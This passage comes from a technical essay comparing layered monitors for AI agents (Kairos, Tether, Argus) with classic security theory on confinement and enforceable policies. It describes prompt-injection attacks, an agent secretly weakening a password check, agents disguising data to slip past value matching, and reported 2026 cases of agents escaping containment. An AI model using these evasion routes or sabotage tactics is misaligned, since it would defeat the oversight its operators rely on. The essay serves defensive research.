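If a test run saves a log, for example, the channel is "file", the direction is "out", the operation is "write", the object is `build/output/log.txt` and the content is the text of the log. The event doesn't include what caused it, which could be a tool call, a compiler or a script. An effect is an outgoing event that would change something outside the virtual machine if Kairos let it through. For each effect, Kairos considers all the events so far and makes one of three decisions:

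- **Release:** the effect takes place.
- **Refuse:** the effect never takes place, and Kairos informs the agent.
- **Defer:** Kairos holds the effect back while the agent carries on, and releases or refuses it later.

Hempel and colleagues derive three guarantees from this design, which together they call confinement:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
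3. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside can ever observe it.

These three properties hold even if the agent is hostile. However, they don't guarantee that the monitor makes good decisions, because a monitor that released everything would satisfy all three.

The guarantees also depend on three assumptions. The monitored channels must be the only ways out of the virtual machine. The company that runs the model must not be working with the attacker, because Kairos logs the agent's traffic with that company but always lets it through. The real computer, the virtual machine software and the monitor must all be trustworthy and work correctly. Hempel and colleagues do not address escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels (hidden ways of signalling) or harm that comes only from the text of the agent's answer.

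The assumption about the model's provider matters in practice because Kairos can't stop tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search. The assumption about correct software is weaker than Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the checker. These points don't settle whether any of this would hold against a very capable agent.

### Deciding as late as possible

AgentBouncer has to decide whether to allow an operation as soon as a program attempts it. This is difficult because the first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work. Kairos can wait, since it only has to decide before the effect becomes irreversible. Some email programs similarly hold a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it.

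Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up a project by following a stranger's guide from the internet. The guide tells it to install a malicious pre-commit hook. Pre-commit hooks are scripts that run whenever someone saves a new version of the project. Many projects use them for harmless jobs such as checking the formatting, so a monitor that refused them all would break a lot of normal work.

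Kairos defers the write. The agent continues as if it had installed the hook, and saves a version of the project. The hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, which Kairos refuses. Kairos now has good evidence against the hook and discards the hook before it reaches the user's real folder. A monitor that had to decide immediately would not have had this evidence. Hempel and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that a monitor can enforce strictly more rules if it can delay actions than if it can only allow them or stop the program.

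How Kairos holds an effect depends on what the effect is. It puts file changes in a separate layer on top of the real folder, so the agent sees them but the folder itself stays the same. If a request needs only an acknowledgement, such as posting a message, Kairos keeps it at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, such as the contents of a web page, Kairos can't defer the request and has to decide whether to allow it before sending it.

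After Kairos defers an effect, the agent may build on it even though it may never happen. Kairos therefore also holds the effects that follow, and allows or refuses the whole group together. If it refuses them, it can discard the files and requests but can't remove them from the model's context, so it sends the agent a notice of what didn't take place. The prototype can keep only one such group open at a time, so when another effect needs holding, Kairos has to decide on the open group first, even if the useful evidence hasn't arrived yet.

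### Where did this value come from?

The operator who deploys Kairos writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. Kairos applies the policy to each effect in three steps:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. Kairos checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient of an email or the command to run, came from a trusted source.
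3. It checks whether the destination may receive any sensitive data that the effect contains.

If the effect passes both checks, Kairos releases it. Otherwise Kairos defers it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's messages and email the summary to anna@example.com, and the policy counts the user's request as a trusted source. The summary contains text that strangers wrote, but Kairos releases the email because the address, which determines where it goes, came from the user. If the agent had found the address in one of the messages, Kairos would have deferred the email.

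Kairos can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text at the boundary. It keeps a list of values from trusted sources and looks for matches, ignoring spaces and capital letters. It searches for sensitive data in a similar way. Matching fails if the agent changes the form of a value, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't do this to hide where a value came from. If it did, the confinement guarantees would still hold, but Kairos might release the wrong effects.

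A judge then decides whether to release the deferred effects. The judge can be a person, but in the experiments it was a separate language model without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects, the origin of their values and the events that led to them. The judge can make mistakes, and the untrusted content it has to read might persuade it to release something harmful. Kairos limits the danger by giving the judge only deferred effects, so it can't overturn a refusal by the policy. If the judge's answer is unreadable or never arrives, Kairos refuses the effect.

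The system includes a fallible judge despite its strict guarantees because the policy covers where a value came from but not what the user wanted. An unfamiliar address in a message could belong to an attacker or to the supplier the user asked the agent to contact. Nobody can list every such case in advance, so the judge has to compare the effect with the task.

### What the judge adds

Hempel and colleagues measured how much the judge matters on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated applications such as a bank and an inbox. It has 629 test cases in which something the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is old by late 2026. They compared Kairos with several other defences, including Progent and CaMeL. Progent restricts tool calls with a policy that a model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a program and controls where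 data may flow in it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict version | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

Kairos stopped nearly all the attacks without making the agent less useful. The agent completed slightly more tasks than it did without a defence, but the researchers ran each configuration only once, so this difference may be due to chance.

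The strict version refuses everything that the full version would defer. It was no better at stopping attacks than the full version, and it completed half as many tasks. On this test, the policy provided the security, while deferral and the judge kept the agent useful. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the judge wrongly refused only one.

AgentDojo's bank and inbox are functions inside a program, so these results come from a test with no virtual machine and no boundary to monitor. The researchers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event. They also specified for the policy which tools' actions could be reversed and which argument of each tool named the destination. A monitor at a real boundary would receive only file operations and web requests. The results are good evidence for the way Kairos makes decisions, but the test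 didn't cover confinement or measure how much worse those decisions become without tool names.

Two other tests show where Kairos struggles. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it learns more. On these tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and tasks that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%. Deferral can lower the success rate when later steps need the real result of an earlier one.

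In AutoDojo, an attacker repeatedly rewrites the malicious instructions to get past the defence. With Kairos, 8.8% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

Hempel and colleagues measured the delay separately, on the real virtual machine, and found that Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. They call this negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply, which is fair for an agent that edits a few files. But a large build with 10,000 file operations in the project folder would take 19 seconds longer if the average held. The judge's model calls also increased the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers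 charge for) by 17.7% when there was no attack.

### Tether: one command, two verdicts

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work one command at a time. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the system calls. A proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether then translates the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks these against a policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

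Tether also keeps a label for each file. In the researchers' main example, `servers.csv` contains a company's inventory and has the label Sensitive, while every other file is Public. The agent may work with the inventory locally and may upload its status report, `report.txt`, to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The policy allows uploads only of Public files. The agent issues three commands:

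| Command | Label of `report.txt` before | Verdict | Label of `report.txt` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and last commands are identical. The first upload was harmless because the report contained only the agent's status, but by the last upload, the inventory had been copied into it. In the earlier notation, x is the same both times but s has changed, so a monitor that received only the command would get one of them wrong. Tether gets both right because the label records the part of s that matters to the rule.

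The copy itself broke no rule, because the inventory was still on the company's machine. If the agent had copied the inventory to the report through a temporary file, the label would have moved with the data and Tether would still have blocked the upload. A single rule therefore covers a chain of copies of any length. The agent could still upload a copy of a Public template.

### Why Tether assumes the worst

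System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether any data moved between them. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes today's date to `b.txt`, Tether treats `b.txt` as if it contained data from `a.txt`. No method can work out the exact flow for every program, so Tether must either miss some real flows or assume some false ones. A missed flow could let a secret out, while a false one can only cause Tether to block something harmless. Sistla and colleagues therefore made Tether over-approximate, assuming a flow wherever there could be one.

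The same caution applies to the agent. When a command prints a file's contents, the text enters the model's context, and anything the agent writes later might include it. Tether handles this by giving the agent a label too. If Public is lower than Sensitive, the two updates are:

- When the agent reads a file: agent's label = the higher of the agent's label and the file's label
- When the agent writes to a file: file's label = the higher of the file's label and the agent's label

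None of the 11 actions lowers the agent's label. Under the policy used in the experiments, an agent that reads one Sensitive file can't send anything to an outside website for the rest of the session, even if it is unrelated to the file. The copy in the example didn't trigger this restriction because the inventory went from one file to another without entering the model's context.

Hempel and colleagues considered spreading labels this way but decided against it because they expected nearly every effect to need a judgement once the agent had read its first untrusted page. Kairos compares values instead, which interrupts the agent less but can lose track of data that changes form. Tether's approach is safer for an agent that might deliberately disguise what it sends, but it could be close to unusable for one that has no intent to deceive and reads strangers' web pages all day.

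Sistla and colleagues also wrote their policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties, including that Secret data (a level above Sensitive) never leaves the local machines. The proofs cover sequences of Tether's 11 actions but not the translation from system calls into those actions, so if Tether missed a copy, the policy would correctly apply its rules to the wrong label. The researchers looked for such errors with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an agent trying to get past the monitor. They found and fixed several gaps, and the agent did not get past the final version.

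### 344 harmful sessions

For the main experiment, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest consists of system administration tasks, and LinuxArena of software engineering tasks on copies of working online services. In some sessions, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its assigned task. The researchers also tested Claude Code's auto mode on the same sessions, once with its usual rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

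| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
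| | Auto mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions. It was clearly better than auto mode on MonitoringBenchHonest, but the two were closer on LinuxArena. With Tether's policy in its instructions, auto mode missed only two harmful sessions there and blocked a third as many harmless ones as Tether did. With or without that policy, auto mode didn't detect attacks inside scripts whose behaviour wasn't apparent from the command.

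Tether blocked 74 harmless sessions. In 50 of them, the agent had changed a protected system file without being asked to, often to install a software package. In seven, it had contacted a website that the task didn't mention. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these cases but could ask the user instead of blocking. The other 17 came from over-approximation. For example, a command that searches every file for a word also opens the secret files, so Tether treated the agent as having read them.

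The false-positive rates may be higher on unfamiliar work, because Sistla and colleagues developed the policy by testing drafts on benchmark sessions and revising them until they no longer blocked too many harmless sessions. The sessions were also recordings, so the agents couldn't respond to a refusal by trying something else. Unlike the AgentDojo test of Kairos, the experiment doesn't measure how many tasks an agent would finish under Tether.

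Even a false-positive rate of 5% could be a nuisance, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that ten of 10,000 sessions are harmful. If Tether performed as well as it did here, it would block all ten. At its overall false-positive rate of 4.7%, it would also block about 470 harmless sessions, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false.

### The sessions that Tether left out

The 100% applies only to sessions in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The researchers excluded sessions they couldn't replay in full, for instance because the task needed an outside service they couldn't imitate. They divided the other excluded sessions into two groups.

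One group of sessions, 36.3% of those in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena, used background processes or databases. Tether stops tracing when the main command finishes, so it can't follow a process that keeps running afterwards. It can detect that a program has contacted a database, but not which records the program read or changed. Sistla and colleagues showed that a stricter policy could intercept these sessions by blocking all such activity or asking the user about it. That would be awkward for an agent that maintains an online shop, for example, because it can do little of its job without the shop's database.

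In the remaining group, 28.2% of sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena, whether a session was harmful depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. Better tracing wouldn't help with these sessions, because a monitor would have to read and understand the content.

Sistla and colleagues give these figures as shares, and it isn't entirely clear what they are shares of. If they are shares of all the sessions the researchers could replay, Tether's main results cover about 36% of MonitoringBenchHonest and only 6% of LinuxArena. The perfect score is impressive for the sessions it covers, but it doesn't measure the share of all attacks that Tether can stop.

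### Permitted operations that betray the task

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in `login.py`, the part of a website that checks passwords. The agent fixes the bug but also makes the program accept any password for one account. At the boundary, this appears as a write to a file the user asked the agent to change. No secret leaves the machine, and the agent contacts no unfamiliar website. Tether's labels provide no grounds for blocking the write, and Kairos could release it because the file's name came from the user.

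Holding the change for longer probably wouldn't help either, because deferral is useful only if the evidence arrives before the monitor has to decide. The malicious pre-commit hook produced that evidence within minutes because it ran while Kairos was still holding it. The weakened password check might do nothing unusual until somebody uses it months later, long after the change has become part of the website.

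Moving the monitor down to the boundary widens this semantic gap. A policy for tool calls can have one rule for refunds and another for charges. At the boundary, both may be requests to the same address of the same payment company. Kairos can decrypt the requests, but they might differ only in a single field whose meaning only the payment company has defined. Hempel and colleagues accept that a policy for events can express only some of the rules that a policy for tools can, and that their judge has to cover the rest. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), who propose an operating system for agents in *AgentKernel*, point out that system calls look normal when an agent writes a file using false information that somebody planted in its memory.

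*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. The system it describes, Argus, lists the files and websites mentioned in the user's request. When a program tries to do something risky, such as sending data or deleting an older file, Argus holds the system call and compares it with the request. It uses fixed checks first, then a language model if those checks can't settle the case. The researchers tested Argus with agents that ran real shell commands, which the AgentDojo test did not do. They judged whether each of 126 attacks had succeeded by looking for the file or network event it was meant to produce, not by counting Argus's alarms.

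GPT-5.1 was the easiest of the four models to attack. Without Argus, 97.3% of the attacks on it succeeded, and with Argus 38.9% did. Results varied a lot with the type of attack. When attackers tried to run their own commands, steal passwords or leak information from build logs, at least 73.3% of the attacks failed for every model. When the attack relied on file reads, searches and web requests like those in the user's task, only 20% to 46.7% failed for three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all of these attacks, but mainly because it refused to follow the planted instructions.

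One would expect this pattern from a semantic gap. The same monitor received the same kind of information throughout, but the agents were much less safe when the attack looked like their normal work. The percentages are rough because there were only 15 attacks of each main type. They also overstate Argus's own contribution, since an attack was counted as stopped if the model ignored it. A different monitor at the same boundary might do better.

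A monitor can narrow the gap by using information from higher layers. Argus and Kairos both give a language model the user's task, which should help it notice when an agent contacts a website that the task doesn't call for. The task helps much less with `login.py`, where the agent changed the right file in the wrong way. Kashyap and colleagues say that Argus offers no guarantee against harm done entirely through permitted operations, such as writing incorrect content to a file that the user wanted edited. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could work with a language model that reads the content and reports what a change does. Tether's guarantees would then depend on that model being right.

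## Can any single choke point see everything that is executed?

In principle, yes. An effect can escape a lone monitor by going around it, by meaning something different to the endpoint, or by breaking a rule in a way that doesn't show at that point. The agent may also have tampered with the monitor, or the effect may be permanent before the monitor responds. A single choke point would be enough if it ruled all of these out:

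1. Every relevant effect passes through it.
2. The monitor reads each effect as the endpoint does.
3. The information available there is enough to decide whether the rule allows the effect.
4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.
5. The monitor can act before the effect becomes irreversible.

Suppose an agent may delete only files that its own test run created, and a script is about to delete forty files. If all five conditions hold, the deletion reaches the monitor, which identifies the same forty files as the operating system will. The monitor has a reliable record of what created each file, and it holds the deletion until it has checked the files against that record. If the monitor's software works correctly, no forbidden deletion goes through.

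The second condition is slightly stricter than necessary. As the payment order showed, a monitor can reach the right verdict without determining exactly how the endpoint will read a message, as long as the rule gives the same verdict for every reading that remains possible.

Whether a monitor meets the conditions also depends on the rule. An inline monitor on an office's only internet link could meet all five conditions for "contact only these three addresses", but it would be useless for the rule about deletions. A rule for a general-purpose coding agent would be closer to "do only what the task requires, and reveal no secrets". None of the three kinds of monitor discussed so far meets all five for that rule.

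| Condition | Network monitor | Tool-call monitor | System-boundary monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every relevant effect passes through it | No: changes to local files never reach the network | No: a tool can do things that its call and output don't mention | Nearly, if the designer closes other routes; tools on the model provider's servers are an exception |
| It reads effects as the endpoint does | Often not, because of ambiguity and encryption | Only when the call spells out the action | Yes for files, less reliably for requests to outside services |
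| It has enough information to decide | No: it has neither the task nor the files | Often, if it has the user's request and the call shows the action | Partly: it can track files and destinations, but not whether the content serves the task |
| The agent cannot alter it | Usually, since it runs on another machine | Only if the agent's tools cannot change the harness | Yes, if it runs outside a virtual machine that the agent cannot escape |
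| It can act in time | Only if it is inline | Before the tool starts, but not while it runs | Yes, for effects that can wait |

A monitor at the system boundary comes closest to seeing everything that is executed, but its main limitation is that it has too little information to decide what to allow. Designers often try to fix this by showing a language model the task and the pending effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to relying on such a model because nobody can specify exactly which actions it will allow in which circumstances. Without that specification, nobody can prove that the model will apply the rule consistently.

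The paper's preferred approach is to translate the user's wishes into a formal policy that an ordinary program can enforce. But the policy would have to match the user's words in every possible situation, and those words are ambiguous. Any automatic check of the translation can therefore give only a probable answer.

### A guard needs a wall

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, picture protection as a wall around each protected thing, with a door and a guard. The monitor is the guard, and the first condition is about the wall, because even a perfect guard can't stop someone who uses a second door.

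Their principle of complete mediation is a strict form of that condition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also distrust systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, since the permission may have changed. AgentBouncer had a related problem when it extended an approval for one file to a whole folder.

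This is advice rather than a theorem. Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and they said the principles "serve best as warnings". A design that violates one may still be safe, but it deserves careful review.

They also explain why it is hard to prove that a system prevents all unauthorized use. This is a negative requirement, so one would have to show that somebody had anticipated every possible threat. By contrast, a tester can check that a program copies files by running it and looking at the copy.

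Another of their principles, that a system should refuse whatever nobody has explicitly permitted, makes this less of a problem. Users will soon complain if an engineer forgets to permit something useful, but nobody may notice for years that something dangerous was never forbidden. For an agent, this means listing the addresses it may contact instead of the ones it may not. The list still has no effect on a route that bypasses the program enforcing it.

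Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how you can run somebody else's program on your private data and be sure that it has no way to pass the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the wrong results are evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Forbidding a program to call any other program, including the operating system, is enough to confine it. Lampson called this total isolation and rejected it as impractical. His more workable rule lets the program call others, as long as each is either trusted or also confined. The trusted programs, above all the operating system, must then block every channel through which data could leak.

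Someone has to list those channels first. Lampson thought there were surprisingly many, though not infinitely many, and he doubted that anyone would find a "rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. He assumed his own short list was complete to make what he called a plausibility argument. His rules therefore specify what a solution must achieve, but they don't prove that any real system achieves it.

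Some channels have to stay open, because a program that returns nothing is useless. Lampson proposed that the customer determine what the program can put into these channels. If full control requires too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information gets through.

Suppose an agent tests secret code in a sealed environment that releases only the number of tests passed, from 0 to 400. With 401 possible results and no other channel open, each run can reveal at most log₂ 401 ≈ 8.6 bits, or roughly one typed character. A one-page written report could reveal more than a thousand times as much. The tight limit has a drawback, though, because the developer would find the report far more useful.

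### Facts that exist only at the endpoint

A monitor on every route can still check the wrong thing. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose gateways passed data between local networks. The system verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once per million bytes. Over time this damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

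"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" proposes an end-to-end check for copying files between computers. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, calculates a checksum and returns it to the sender for comparison. This catches errors on the disk, in memory or on the network. The check is needed even with a more reliable network, because errors can also occur outside the network.

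Lower-level checks are still useful for speed. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, the chance that all n packets of a file arrive is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% for 100 packets and under 1% for 500. The sender of a large file would almost always have to start again. The network should fix most losses but doesn't have to fix them all.

For file copying, the end-to-end argument is close to a proof. Saltzer and colleagues call it a guideline when it is applied more generally to where a function should go, and they warn that designers must take care to identify the right ends. They also point out that a network can confirm that a message arrived, but the sender usually wants to know whether the receiver acted on it. Similarly, a monitor's record that the bank received a payment order doesn't show whether the bank paid.

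To detect the agent's weakening of the password check in `login.py`, an end-to-end test would try to log in to the running website with wrong passwords. This tests the effect directly, no matter which route the agent used to change the program. However, the change affected only one account, so a tester who tried other accounts would find nothing wrong. It is clear where to check in this case, but somebody still has to think of a test that covers the affected account.

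Security monitors can belong inside the network as well as at the ends. The file-copying argument assumes that both computers are working to produce an accurate copy. Saltzer and colleagues treat programs that deliberately send out confidential data as a separate case, for which they support a control inside the network that automatically encrypts all traffic. A designer can't rely on a program to prevent leaks if that program might be the source.

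### On whose authority?

Sometimes a monitor checks every access and reads each one correctly, but doesn't know whom the program is acting for. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected folder, so it had permission to write there. It also wrote debugging notes to any file the user named.

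One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission, and let it overwrite the billing records.

The operating system checked the write and correctly found that the compiler had permission to change the file. But the compiler was using its permission for a user who had no right to change that file, and it had no way to pass that information to the operating system. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not keep their authority separate.

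Tymshare first let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A user without a token for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, so the compiler would never have to decide whose permission applied.

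A single counterexample is enough to show that checking every access doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Whether capabilities are the best remedy is a separate question, on which Hardy offers experience and design advice. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved within a formal model that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different. This supports Hardy's view that the choice between them matters, but it doesn't show that capabilities prevent every such mistake.

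AI agents are especially prone to this confusion because they use their user's permissions while working on text that other people wrote. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, discusses a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox determines whether the agent can reach the reservation system. Limiting what the agent may do there requires a different kind of rule, which the monitor can apply only if it can tell who holds each reservation.

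### Rules that no run-time monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved a limit on what monitors can do if they work by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors are examples.

Let σ be the sequence of steps in a run, and let p(σ) be true if the monitor accepts it. Schneider derives three requirements:

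- The monitor must judge each run by itself, because it sees only the run that is happening and not the others that might have happened.
- If p(τ) is false for some sequence τ, then p must also be false for every longer sequence that begins with τ. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right, since the program might stop first.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

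Rules that meet these requirements are called safety properties. Roughly, a safety property holds if some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send a message.

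A monitor can't exactly enforce a rule against revealing information, because whether a run breaks the rule depends on what the agent would have done if the information had been different. Suppose an agent reads a secret and then reports "all is well". The report gives part of the secret away if a different secret would have led the agent to write "there is a problem", but reveals nothing if the agent would have written "all is well" regardless. The monitor sees the same run in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

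The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every message a program sends after reading a secret. This prevents the program from revealing the secret in a later message, but it also blocks many harmless messages. Tether makes the same tradeoff by treating anything an agent writes as if it might contain whatever the agent has read. Its false alarms result partly from Schneider's limit, so more careful programming could reduce them but not eliminate them.

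A monitor also can't enforce rules that require something to happen eventually. It can stop an agent from releasing software before running the tests, but it can't make the agent run them. However long the agent delays, it might still run them later, so the monitor can never determine that the agent has broken the rule.

Schneider noted that some safety properties are unenforceable too, because the monitor can't stop the thing that completes the violation. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise. They distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and they give two examples:

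- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A monitor can enforce this. It can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse the login.
- The system must answer every request within three units of time. A monitor can't enforce this, because what breaks the rule is the passage of time.

In their model, a monitor can enforce a rule only if each violation comes from an action that the monitor can prevent. This formalizes the fifth condition. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from searching the web after it reads a secret, but the search tool runs on the model provider's servers, where the customer's monitor can't stop it. The monitor can't enforce that rule as written, but it could refuse to let the agent read the secret in any session where the search tool is available.

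Of the five classic arguments, only Schneider's has a general theorem about monitors. The theorem assumes several of the conditions, namely that the monitor receives every relevant step, that the program can't tamper with it, and that it can stop the program. Even the simple rule about sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send one. Schneider warns that there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". This is the same problem Lampson had in listing the channels.

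The theorem applies to monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. It doesn't cover tools that analyse a program's code before it runs, which can sometimes establish what the program would do in every possible run, or monitors that can insert or suppress actions. A designer who can use either may be able to enforce more.

### Where the comparison with intrusion detection breaks down

Network monitors in the 1990s protected machines whose owners wanted protection. Handley and colleagues note that Bro's design assumes at least one end of each conversation is trustworthy. An attacker could choose the message x, but the defender controlled most of the hidden facts s, such as the target's operating system. A defender who learned those facts could often work out what the message would do.

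An AI agent chooses the messages and can also change many of the facts hidden from the monitor. It writes the script, sets the variables that the script uses, and may start the program that receives the result. Honest agents do this routinely in normal work. However detailed a monitor's model of the endpoint is, the monitor can't be designed on the assumption that the endpoint is fixed and trustworthy.

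Agents, unlike intruders, also have a legitimate reason to be on the system. A network operator who correctly identifies an intruder can block all of its traffic and lose nothing, but a company that blocks its own agent loses the work it wanted done. The company's monitor therefore has to separate the agent's good actions from its bad ones. This is closer to the problem Anderson's panel faced in 1972, when it assumed that the attacker already had an account.

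The earlier condition for a reliable verdict still applies because it doesn't depend on who is honest, but it is harder to meet when the agent can change the facts the monitor needs.

A developer securing an AI agent has a large advantage, though, because they build the environment it runs in. They can give the agent a single known shell, a copy of the project instead of the original, and no network connection at all, whereas a network operator in 1998 could not redesign the internet or replace every machine on the site. If the test suite needs sample data from a website, the developer can download it beforehand, which leaves the monitor with one fewer channel of traffic to interpret.

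Removing channels is more reliable than monitoring them, but the developer has to know which ones the agent needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's job depends on what the user asks for and can change while the agent is working.

There is also pressure to add channels, because an agent with more access can do more work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a year earlier the company would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that level of access is now routine. Anthropic thinks that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. The defender still has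 an advantage, but each new channel reduces it.

### Can system-level controls contain a capable model?

Researchers disagree about whether controls outside the model, such as sandboxes and reference monitors, will keep working as models improve. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites Matthew Green for the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit a weakness in whatever confines it. If so, the fourth condition fails, and the first probably does too.

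According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal evaluation reached outside systems in July 2026 despite controls meant to isolate them. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier endorses another author's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Such a machine has too much attack surface, meaning code an attacker can reach that might contain a flaw.

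The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly these skills are improving. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

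AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, not how they behave when deployed. Breaking into a company network is also a different task from escaping a small container built to hold an agent. But both depend on finding flaws the designers missed, and the models got much better at that within eight months.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the failures so far come from incomplete implementations and don't show that containment is inherently ineffective. It argues that the systems that failed did not apply principles such as complete mediation across the whole boundary. It recommends using small, purpose-built mechanisms and treating the model as a potential attacker of the monitor. It also acknowledges that such systems are difficult to build and validate, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose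 services.

The paper claims three advantages for explicit policies. People can explain each decision by pointing to a rule. They can check the policy and its enforcement against a specification, rather than only testing known attacks. They can also tighten the policy without undoing earlier protections, because removing permitted actions leaves every earlier prohibition in place, provided the enforcement is correct.

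Schneider's work supports the last of these claims, since forbidding more runs can never violate a safety property. But he also points out that the strictest policy permits no runs at all, which would contain an agent completely but also make it useless.

The two sides disagree less than it appears. The reply makes a good case that a correct implementation would contain an agent, but the objection is that people won't manage to build one. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about negative requirements favours the objectors, because nobody can test a container against flaws that nobody has thought of. In the reply's favour, a developer can make the container much smaller than an ordinary virtual machine and use capable models to look for its flaws before an agent runs inside it. The evidence so far counts heavily against off-the-shelf containers, but there is little evidence either way about small,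 purpose-built ones facing the strongest models.

Even a perfect container wouldn't meet the third condition. The agent that weakened `login.py` didn't need to escape from anything, because the user had asked it to change that file.

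## How should monitors at several layers be combined?

Combining monitors helps most when each has information the others lack. Suppose the developer's agent calls `make test`, and during the run a program connects to an unfamiliar server. A tool-call monitor receives the developer's request and the command, which looks harmless. An operating-system monitor records the connection, which looks ordinary because programs often open connections. Together, the two records are suspicious because nothing in the request or the command explains the connection.

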